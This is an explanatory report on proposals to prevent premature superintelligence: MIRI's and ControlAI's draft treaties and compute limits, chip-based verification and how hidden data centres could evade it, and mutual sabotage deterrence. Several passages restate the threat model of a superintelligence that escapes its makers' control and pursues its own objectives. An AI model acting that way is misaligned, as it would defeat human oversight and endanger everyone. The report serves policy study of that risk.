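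A single laboratory would end the race, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners. But having one laboratory would not solve alignment, and a mistake in that laboratory could be as fatal as one in a company. Whoever controlled the laboratory would also control a technology that nobody else had.

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, outlined one in December 2024. The name is a little misleading for a project meant to have a monopoly. CERN's members share a machine that none of them could easily afford alone, but they do not forbid anyone else to build one, and CERN publishes its results. MAGIC would have to guard its results closely. It is more like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

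*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others at ControlAI published in October 2024, proposes that countries first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up lasting international institutions, including a safety agency and a joint laboratory, and only after that develop more powerful AI that people could control. This order gives researchers time to work on safety before the laboratory builds anything dangerous, but governments must first agree to a halt.

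The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which the Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi convened in July 2024, wants President Trump to offer China a treaty that would prevent superintelligence without creating a global tyranny. It hopes to persuade him through people he listens to, among them JD Vance, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. In a fundraising post, Guerreschi says the coalition has ten member organisations, $60,000 in funding and a 350-page memo on how to reach these people.

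The Baruch Plan, after which the coalition is named, failed despite an American president's support, so this approach could fail too. Guerreschi points out that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, but a leader who calls for governance may still refuse to admit foreign inspectors.

### The case for a ban

Some campaigners do not want anyone, including an international laboratory, to build superintelligence until people know how to control it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft treaty with this aim. Miotti wrote it while working at Conjecture, an AI company in London. The treaty would ban any AI system whose development took more than an agreed amount of computation. Countries would also prepare for emergencies, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban.

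Miotti made the argument for general readers in a June 2026 essay in the online magazine *Persuasion*. Miotti argues that international security is based on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons, but that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, so no country has an interest in building one or in anyone else building one.

He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be enforceable because so few companies make advanced AI chips and the equipment to produce them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. But better chips and algorithms could make superintelligence cheap enough to build in secret within a few years. He therefore wants the United States to ban it domestically now and then seek an international agreement.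 Member countries would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing.

Miotti argues that people who think international control of AI is unrealistic would have said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the number of countries with the bomb has risen from one to nine since then, and fear of retaliation may explain their restraint better than any treaty. If a single superintelligence could destroy humanity, a treaty that worked only as well as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a failure.

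### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI tried to design a treaty that would not fail even once. Each of the draft's fifteen articles has notes on its precedents in earlier treaties. The researchers call the draft an illustration, since they are not experts in international law, and describe its numbers as best guesses.

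The draft limits the computation that developers may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a calculation.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
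| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. President Biden's order made companies report training runs above a threshold a hundred times higher than MIRI's limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Under MIRI's limits, people could continue to use these models but not substantially improve them.

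To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under favourable assumptions, they can carry out about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach that level in less than three hours. The threshold therefore exempts hobbyists but covers anyone who could break the ban quickly.

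Owners of larger groups of chips could keep them and go on running existing AI, but they would have to house them at sites open to inspection. Each country would:

- register its chips within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before moving any of them, and wait for approval;
- let inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre;
- refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement without special permission;
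- count broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

A limit on computation would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/81 as much after four years, so a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under the limit.

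The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, new approaches to AI that might need fewer chips, and improvements to the chips themselves. A committee would decide which of this work to ban and which only to monitor. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors might interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The precedent is an American law of 1946 that made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government.

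Two bodies would run the agreement. A technical body would keep the registers, organise inspections and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would sit above it and act only when both agreed. The head of the technical body could tighten the rules alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days.

The draft would have no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agree on which methods work, even if that takes decades. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. North Korea kept its nuclear plants when it left the NPT, and this clause would stop a country from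 doing the same with AI hardware.

No government would have to accept all this at once. The plan has six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.
2. They set up direct lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most important systems each year, and give notice of large training runs.
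3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. But the draft is already becoming outdated. It mainly controls training, because in August 2025 its drafters did not think existing models could speed up AI research much. METR has since suggested that Anthropic's models of July 2026 may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this. If running an existing model can help someone build a better one, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive.

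### Compared with the Baruch Plan and the NPT

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | NPT, 1968 | MIRI's draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Uranium, thorium and all dangerous nuclear work | The spread of nuclear weapons, and nuclear material in countries without them | AI chips, large training runs and some AI research |
| Who inspects | An international authority, which also runs the most dangerous plants | The IAEA | A technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks |
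| What happens to a violator | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | The IAEA can report it to the Security Council | Sanctions first, then possibly sabotage or military strikes |
| Who can block a penalty | No country | Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council | The United States or China can block the council's penalties, but not sanctions or strikes by individual members |
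| What the leader gives up | Its bombs, once controls are working | No weapons immediately, but it promises to negotiate towards disarmament | Further progress, though it keeps its existing models |

MIRI's draft is as ambitious as the Baruch Plan, but it avoids one of that plan's main faults. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to stop pursuing atomic bombs while the United States still had its own. Under the draft, the United States and China would stop developing more advanced AI at the same time and have equal votes. American companies would still keep whatever lead their existing models and larger stock of chips gave them, which China might think unfair.

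Baruch wanted no veto on atomic matters, but MIRI's draft gives one to each of the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Either could block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because the Executive Council can order one only by consensus. Inspectors would still watch the declared sites, and each country's spies would look for hidden ones. But if the evidence pointed to a secret American or Chinese project, that country could veto any penalty from the council. Other members would have to act on their own, first with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed to stop a great power, only the threat of force would be left, as under the Baruch Plan.

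### Enforcing a ban by force

MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already said this more bluntly in *Time* in March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. He argued that six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large group of AI chips, he wrote, others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

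Under Article XII of MIRI's draft, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate if it followed these rules.

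Attacking a data centre to enforce the agreement could start a war. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that damaged Iran's centrifuges, made public in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but a strike on a data centre in China or the United States would hit a country that does. The promise not to retaliate would not help much, since a country under attack would probably deny that it had broken the rules, and countries outside the agreement would have promised nothing. The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI is not an armed attack.

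MIRI replies that force is less likely to be used when the threat of it is known, and that superintelligence would be worse than war. Yudkowsky and Soares take this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, argues that a ban needs strict enforcement because some reckless government might defy it.

Whether a strike would be worth the risk depends on the chance that it would cause a nuclear war and the chance that the AI project would otherwise kill everyone. A full nuclear war might kill five billion of the world's eight billion people, while an unfriendly superintelligence might kill all eight billion. If only those lives count, a strike saves more lives than it takes on average when the chance of war is less than 1.6 times the chance that the project would kill everyone. MIRI thinks the project would be close to 100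 per cent certain to do so, which would justify almost any strike on this measure. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Even if that entire risk came from one data centre, they should oppose bombing it if the chance of nuclear war was above about 0.6 per cent. People who agree about the danger of war can therefore disagree about Article XII because they differ on the danger from AI.

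### Would it work for software made by companies?

A common objection to an IAEA for AI is that its inspectors could not count what they were supposed to control. A country that uses uranium for a bomb no longer has it for a reactor, but anyone can copy an AI model without removing the original. Most serious proposals, including MIRI's, therefore control chips instead. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who developed this idea in detail, recognised that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controls on chips may no longer keep a model out of dangerous hands once someone has published its weights. A treaty is therefore much better at slowing the development of new models than at recalling existing ones.

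Another difference is that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. This matters less than it may seem, because governments have often restricted companies to carry out a treaty. After the United States joined the ban on chemical weapons, Congress applied it to American firms in a 1998 law. The American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The order that disabled Anthropic's models shows that the government can act quickly against an AI company. The companies' lobbying power is a bigger obstacle than the fact that they are private.

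### Would governments agree without a Hiroshima?

By 1946 the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what an atomic bomb could do. Several of the studies that Hatz reviewed note that AI has had no comparable event, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to stop advanced AI development. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk.

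Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone used it widely. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, a precedent that MIRI cites. But no country's power or economy depended on blinding lasers. The bombing of Hiroshima did not lead to quick agreement. The Baruch Plan failed within months, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. A serious accident with AI might persuade governments to act, if it was small enough for them to recover from.

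Governments also rarely give up an advantage. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist surrendering sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. It suggests building trust first, through shared technical standards and outside audits, and giving every member a stake in an organisation that pays for safe uses of AI. ControlAI calls the power that countries give up in arms control "largely symbolic". That claim is hard to accept, because under MIRI's draft inspectors would need some way to check even the data centres of armed forces and intelligence agencies.

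Leaders have given up existing weapons when they expected a race to leave them worse off. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap dozens of large warships. Japan had to accept a smaller fleet than the other two, came to resent this, and left the treaty at the end of 1936. The example shows that a leading power will sometimes limit itself, but also that a rival may not accept a lower limit for long.

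The argument for giving up a lead in AI is stronger than the argument for scrapping battleships, but only for someone who believes that superintelligence would escape its makers' control. A government that expects to control it will see the treaty as a request to give up the most valuable technology in history. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a reason for the two countries to stop together, but it also gives China a reason to consider waiting six months before signing.

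### Could the controllers abuse their power?

An organisation that can find every large data centre, follow researchers and forbid some kinds of science would be useful to a dictator. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule. They list other drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and damage to industry and financial markets.

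They reply that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. A treaty would give everyone else time to prevent that. This answer is hard to reconcile with MIRI's main argument that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods. It is more persuasive to readers who doubt that argument, since they have more reason to worry about a company whose AI obeys it.

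Scher and colleagues also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries, but their draft treaty gives countries other than the United States and China little control. Those two could stop each other from misusing the agreement, but nobody could stop them if they agreed. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on changes unless the two founders admitted them to the Executive Council. Washington and Beijing could therefore rewrite the treaty without the consent of a country that had already given up its chips.

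## Could an AI treaty be verified?

Within a few years, inspectors could probably check whether the data centres they know about are obeying an AI treaty. Finding data centres that a government has hidden would be harder, and will become harder still as better software reduces the number of chips needed to train a powerful AI. Nuclear inspectors face the same two tasks and have been much better at checking known sites than at finding secret ones.

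### How nuclear inspection works

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied how governments check that others are keeping nuclear agreements. Under the NPT, a country without nuclear weapons must declare how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. IAEA inspectors then check the declaration by counting and weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched the stored material.

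Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency look for the loss of a "significant quantity", the agency's estimate of how much material it takes to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Some critics think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half as much. The agency usually inspects a site every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material there into a weapon.

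Inspectors can test a random sample instead of everything. If someone has tampered with 10 of 100 containers, testing 20 at random gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. For the most sensitive materials, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection.

But an audit cannot find a factory that a country never declared. Iraq nearly built a bomb in secret plants while inspectors were visiting its declared ones. In response, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country and wipe surfaces to pick up stray particles of nuclear material. Inspectors mostly learn where to look from national intelligence agencies. Many countries have still not accepted the protocol.

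The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without the IAEA. At first they relied on satellites, because the Soviet government thought foreign inspectors would spy. From 1987 they also exchanged lists of their missiles, sent teams to count and measure them, and stationed 30 people outside certain missile factories to examine anything large enough to contain a banned weapon.

Baker found that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but there were only a few known attempts to cheat, and nobody can count undetected violations. Before the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's weaker system repeatedly missed secret facilities.

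### Chips in place of uranium

Verifying an AI treaty would mean counting advanced chips, as Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises this line of argument, which holds that computing power is a better target for regulation than data or algorithms because large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, governments can block chip sales, and anyone can measure computation in operations.

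The supply of advanced AI chips is easier to watch than the supply of uranium, because uranium turned out to be plentiful, while the chips come from very few places. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, and only three companies make the fast memory the chips need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

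Most nuclear methods have some counterpart for AI:

| Nuclear method | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring stocks of material | A register of chips and their locations | No international body can demand one |
| Weighing and testing material | Counting chips and checking what they computed | The computations may be secret |
| Seals and cameras | The same, on server cabinets and doors | Inspectors need regular access |
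| Satellites | Looking for large cooling systems | Small data centres look like other buildings |
| Watching trade in nuclear equipment | Following chips from the factory | Smuggling, and chips sold before the treaty |
| Inspections of suspect sites | The same | Someone must first suspect the site |
| Wiping surfaces for nuclear particles | None | Chips leave no such trace |

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools for use with AI, three of them in detail. A public database of news, patents and shipping records about AI was among the easiest to copy, because independent researchers could start one without permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies came next. Krawec rated a compulsory list of each data centre's hardware the least feasible of the three, since it would need an authority with the power to demand it.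 This is awkward for a treaty, because all nuclear accounting starts from such a list.

Chips are harder to monitor than uranium. Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can find later, but chips leave no similar trace in a room once they are removed. The same chip can also run a permitted chatbot one day and train a banned model the next, so inspectors would need to know how chips are used as well as how many there are. Even a perfect register of chips would not show who had copies of a trained model.

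### Finding out what the chips are doing

Baker later moved to RAND and worked on a more detailed design. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, any one of which might expose a violation by itself:

1. security features inside the chips that record what they do;
2. devices on the network that intercept data passing between chips;
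3. sensors that measure electricity use and similar signals, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. spying by national intelligence agencies.

If each layer had only an even chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but a government that can frighten its engineers into silence might defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

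The technical layers have to reveal whether a computation broke the rules without revealing the computation itself, which may contain commercial or military secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how this could work:

1. As a data centre runs, it produces a short code from each program, model and set of data. The code does not reveal the original, but even a small change to the original would produce a different code.
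2. The inspectors keep the codes.
3. The data centre's owner later sends the original material to a neutral data centre, which both governments have helped to build and guard.
4. Computers there produce the codes again, to confirm that the material is genuine. They then test whether the work obeyed the treaty and report only the result.

Some leading chips already have features that could produce the codes, though these features may not withstand attack by a powerful government. Special network devices could produce the codes instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of using such devices to record a data centre's traffic as evidence of how its owner had used the centre. The method does not reveal undeclared computers.

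How soon any of this could be ready varies greatly:

| Method | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Now, if governments allow access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Mostly now, but nobody knows how well they would work | Baker and colleagues |
| New devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of concentrated work | Harack and colleagues |
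| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-resistant counters built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Ansari |
| Full checks on the computations in data centres | Not now, but likely after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) are two years old, and Harack's and Baker's groups wrote in mid-2025. None of the estimates allows for governments that start late. Baker and colleagues are also more cautious than they appear in the table. They expect that cheats will be able to get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. One method can already recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic with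 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

The methods a treaty most needs are therefore the least developed. Inspectors could make up for some of this with more access. An inspector inside the data centre needs no new technology to check that a chip is switched off, and can have the power cut as a last resort. But governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

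### Hidden data centres

All of these methods work only on data centres that inspectors know about. Epoch AI has used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but not necessarily to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could identify many of the remaining owners, but that around a million chips might still be unaccounted for.

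From above, the cooling equipment is what gives a data centre away:

- **10,000 Nvidia H100 chips** use about 10 megawatts, as much as some 8,000 American homes. They usually need rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building.
- **1,000 chips** can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a hotel.
- **100 chips** fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

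In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Electricity records are of limited help because factories and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power day and night. A government trying to hide a data centre could make it harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret site with as many as 100,000 chips, though it would be difficult to conceal.

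Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to find the ones sold before the treaty, which would gradually wear out. Tracking would also help detect a cheat who spreads training over many small sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips, each small enough to escape inspection under MIRI's draft treaty, together have more computing power than one secret data centre with 1,000. Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that such distributed training will work almost as well as training in one place.

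### How long would a fixed limit last?

A simple calculation shows how hidden chips and better software combine. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Suppose that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The banned run then takes

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

The training would take 29 days on 1,000 chips and about five years on 16. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same result takes 1/27 as much computation, and 16 chips can produce it in 67 days.

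The limit in *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, is 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times as high. The table shows how long it would take to train a model that sits exactly at each limit today:

| Chips | MIRI's limit, now | MIRI's limit, after three years | ControlAI's limit, now | ControlAI's limit, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days | 5,000 years | 180 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 day | 79 years | 3 years |
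| 10,000 | 3 days | 3 hours | 8 years | 107 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 15 minutes | 289 days | 11 days |

Both assumptions are rough. The earlier estimate that 16 chips would need two years assumed that they ran at full speed, while the calculation here assumes 40 per cent of that speed. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so the real times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues cite the threefold gain as an estimate of progress in algorithms. If efficiency only doubled each year, 16 chips would need 226 days after three years instead of 67. Improvements that researchers make on huge clusters may also work less well on small ones.

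Even allowing for these doubts, a fixed limit would not work for long. To stop developers from training the same model, MIRI's limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² operations after three years. After a little more than four years, it would reach 10²², the level below which the draft requires no approval. Covering smaller groups of chips would not solve the problem either, because inspectors would have to lower the exemption from 16 chips to less than one to make the forbidden run take five years again.

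A higher limit is much easier to verify, because breaking it takes either a data centre large enough to find or many years of work, but it also permits far more powerful AI. ControlAI's limit would suit a government that thinks today's models are safe and wants to prevent much larger ones. A government that fears models not much more powerful than today's would need something closer to MIRI's limit, and violations would be harder to find.

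### Three inspections or seven

Better technology would not settle how much checking is enough. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests partly because the superpowers could not agree how many inspections it would take to tell them from earthquakes. Early that year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, a commentary for War on the Rocks, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The visits also gave inspectors an opportunity to spy. The two governments also disagreed on other points, including how the inspections would work.

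Technical doubt gives opponents of a treaty a respectable reason to reject it, but removing the doubt does not make them agree. A network built around 300 sensor stations now monitors the world for nuclear tests, yet the complete ban agreed in 1996 is still not in force. Governments have also signed agreements they could not fully check. According to Baker, American intelligence agencies doubted that they could verify a 2002 treaty with Russia on their own once an older treaty expired. They still expected Russia to comply, because keeping the extra warheads would be expensive. That reasoning does not apply to AI, because a country that cheated could expect to gain a great deal.

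Daley argues that progress in one part of verification can make another part worse. If AI gets better at analysing inspection records, for example, it will catch more violations but also extract more secrets, which gives the inspected country a reason to hand over less. He suggests that the United States and China might begin by warning each other of large training runs, without limiting them. Even this would appeal less to a country that expected a small lead to become permanent.

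Baker's history supports starting modestly, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those governments overcame with nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has told inspectors where its nuclear power stations are, and the superpowers even disclosed their missile bases. However, his conclusion concerns rules for large training runs on specialised chips, and it depends on being able to check those chips securely, which is not yet possible.

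Some preparation has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) sets out ways for the US and China to turn general promises about AI safety into specific claims that each could check. The group includes Chinese and Western researchers, among them Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge centre's first executive director. They do not claim the methods are ready, and they call for more testing and for talks with officials and companies.

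### What would be good enough?

Verification does not have to catch every violation. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan on arms control, defended the treaty on medium-range missiles by a standard that required the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it.

This standard is harder to apply to AI than to missiles or plutonium. The IAEA knows roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody knows how much computation makes a superintelligence, so an AI treaty has no equivalent of the significant quantity. MIRI deals with this by setting its limit very low. Many existing models already exceed it, so a country that went slightly over the limit would probably not create anything catastrophic. To reach a dangerous level it would have to continue in secret for longer, which would make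 it easier to catch. If spies and whistleblowers had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a project each month, they would have a 92 per cent chance of exposing it within two years.

The response also has to come sooner than it does for nuclear material. Inspectors can take back stolen plutonium, but they can never be sure they have every copy of a finished AI model, so they need to discover the project before training ends. A thousand hidden chips could exceed MIRI's limit in 29 days, so a monthly visit might come too late, and declared data centres would need continuous monitoring. Exceeding ControlAI's limit would take 100,000 chips more than nine months, which would give governments time to investigate and debate their response.

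Someone who thinks that a single superintelligence would kill everyone may find even a 95 per cent chance of detection too low. But a government thinking of cheating would have to consider both that chance and the sanctions or attack that might follow, and most might decide not to try. The treaty should also be compared with having no treaty, in which case the same project could go ahead openly.

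## Could deterrence hold AI development back?

Threats of sabotage might slow a race to superintelligence, but they would probably be much less reliable than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and retaliation would destroy the attacker. A dangerous AI project would grow gradually and partly out of sight, and an attack might delay it by only a few months. One advantage of deterrence over a treaty is that a government can begin without anyone else's agreement.

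### Superintelligence Strategy

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They wanted the United States to do three things at once:

- deter rivals from racing to superintelligence by being ready to disable any project that tried, and accept that rivals would do the same;
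- keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile governments, somewhat as countries guard uranium;
- stay competitive, for example by making more AI chips at home in case China attacked Taiwan.

They called the first part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff that RAND's analysts had studied. They opposed a national crash programme because they expected rivals to see it as a bid for domination. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they suggested that Vladimir Putin might also threaten sabotage, since Russia has little chance of getting superintelligence first.

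Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). He assumes that the United States is ahead, though the roles could be reversed:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore takes action that delays American AI by at least six months.
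3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

If American leaders foresee all this, they have little reason to begin. The first claim does not depend on whether the United States could control its AI, because China would face domination by an AI under American control and possibly destruction by an uncontrolled one. A government can therefore support MAIM without deciding which danger is more likely.

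Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent and each of the others about 60 per cent, assuming that the earlier claims hold. Multiplying these gives a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI down. The estimate is a personal judgement. It mostly covers successful sabotage, although ideally the threat would be convincing enough that nobody had to carry it out.

Hendrycks and his colleagues predicted that states would behave this way and recommended making the arrangement more stable. Someone can accept the prediction but dislike the result. Delaney explains that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than one shared with China.

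### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack that has already begun | A project that might succeed later |
| How clear the trigger is | Usually clear within minutes | Gradual and partly hidden |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Delays or disables an AI project |
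| Whether the other side can prevent it | No, because enough weapons survive | Perhaps, by protecting the project or finishing it first |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war, indefinitely | No superintelligence for some years |

Peter Wildeford and Delaney listed several of these differences in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They also pointed out that sabotage can be hard to trace, whereas a country under nuclear attack normally knows who fired the missiles.

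Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics were judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argued that MAIM does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, because it threatens to stop a project before the project succeeds. They added that it doesn't matter who carried out the sabotage, because a government that expects to lose its project has a reason not to start. They compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

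This answers the point about tracing attacks, but it makes MAIM a different kind of threat. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses Cold War logic because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first. The comparison with Iran is also weak, since Iran has no nuclear weapons.

### When would a state attack?

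In a simple model of such a threat, a government attacks a rival's AI project when *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the project will let the rival dominate the government, *L* is the government's loss if that happens, and *C* is the expected harm from retaliation.

Let *L* be 100, and suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that would cause a loss of 200. Then *C* is 20, and the government attacks once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. If the attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, it prevents only half the expected loss, so *p* must exceed 40 per cent.

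| Chance that an attack starts a war | Attack if *p* exceeds (sabotage certain to work) | Attack if *p* exceeds (sabotage works half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | Never | Never |

The threshold depends on how much the government fears domination, how likely it thinks war is, and how far it trusts its own saboteurs. A rival cannot observe any of these directly. A rival that thinks the threshold is 40 per cent when it is 20 may cross it without knowing.

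The government is also unsure about *p*. Suppose the rival builds an enormous data centre. The value of *p* is 2 per cent if the centre is for an ordinary consumer service and 30 per cent if it is for automated AI research. While the government thinks the two purposes equally likely, *p* averages 16 per cent and the government holds back. If it then reads an intelligence report and decides that research is 70 per cent likely, *p* rises to 21.6 per cent and it attacks, although the rival has done nothing new.

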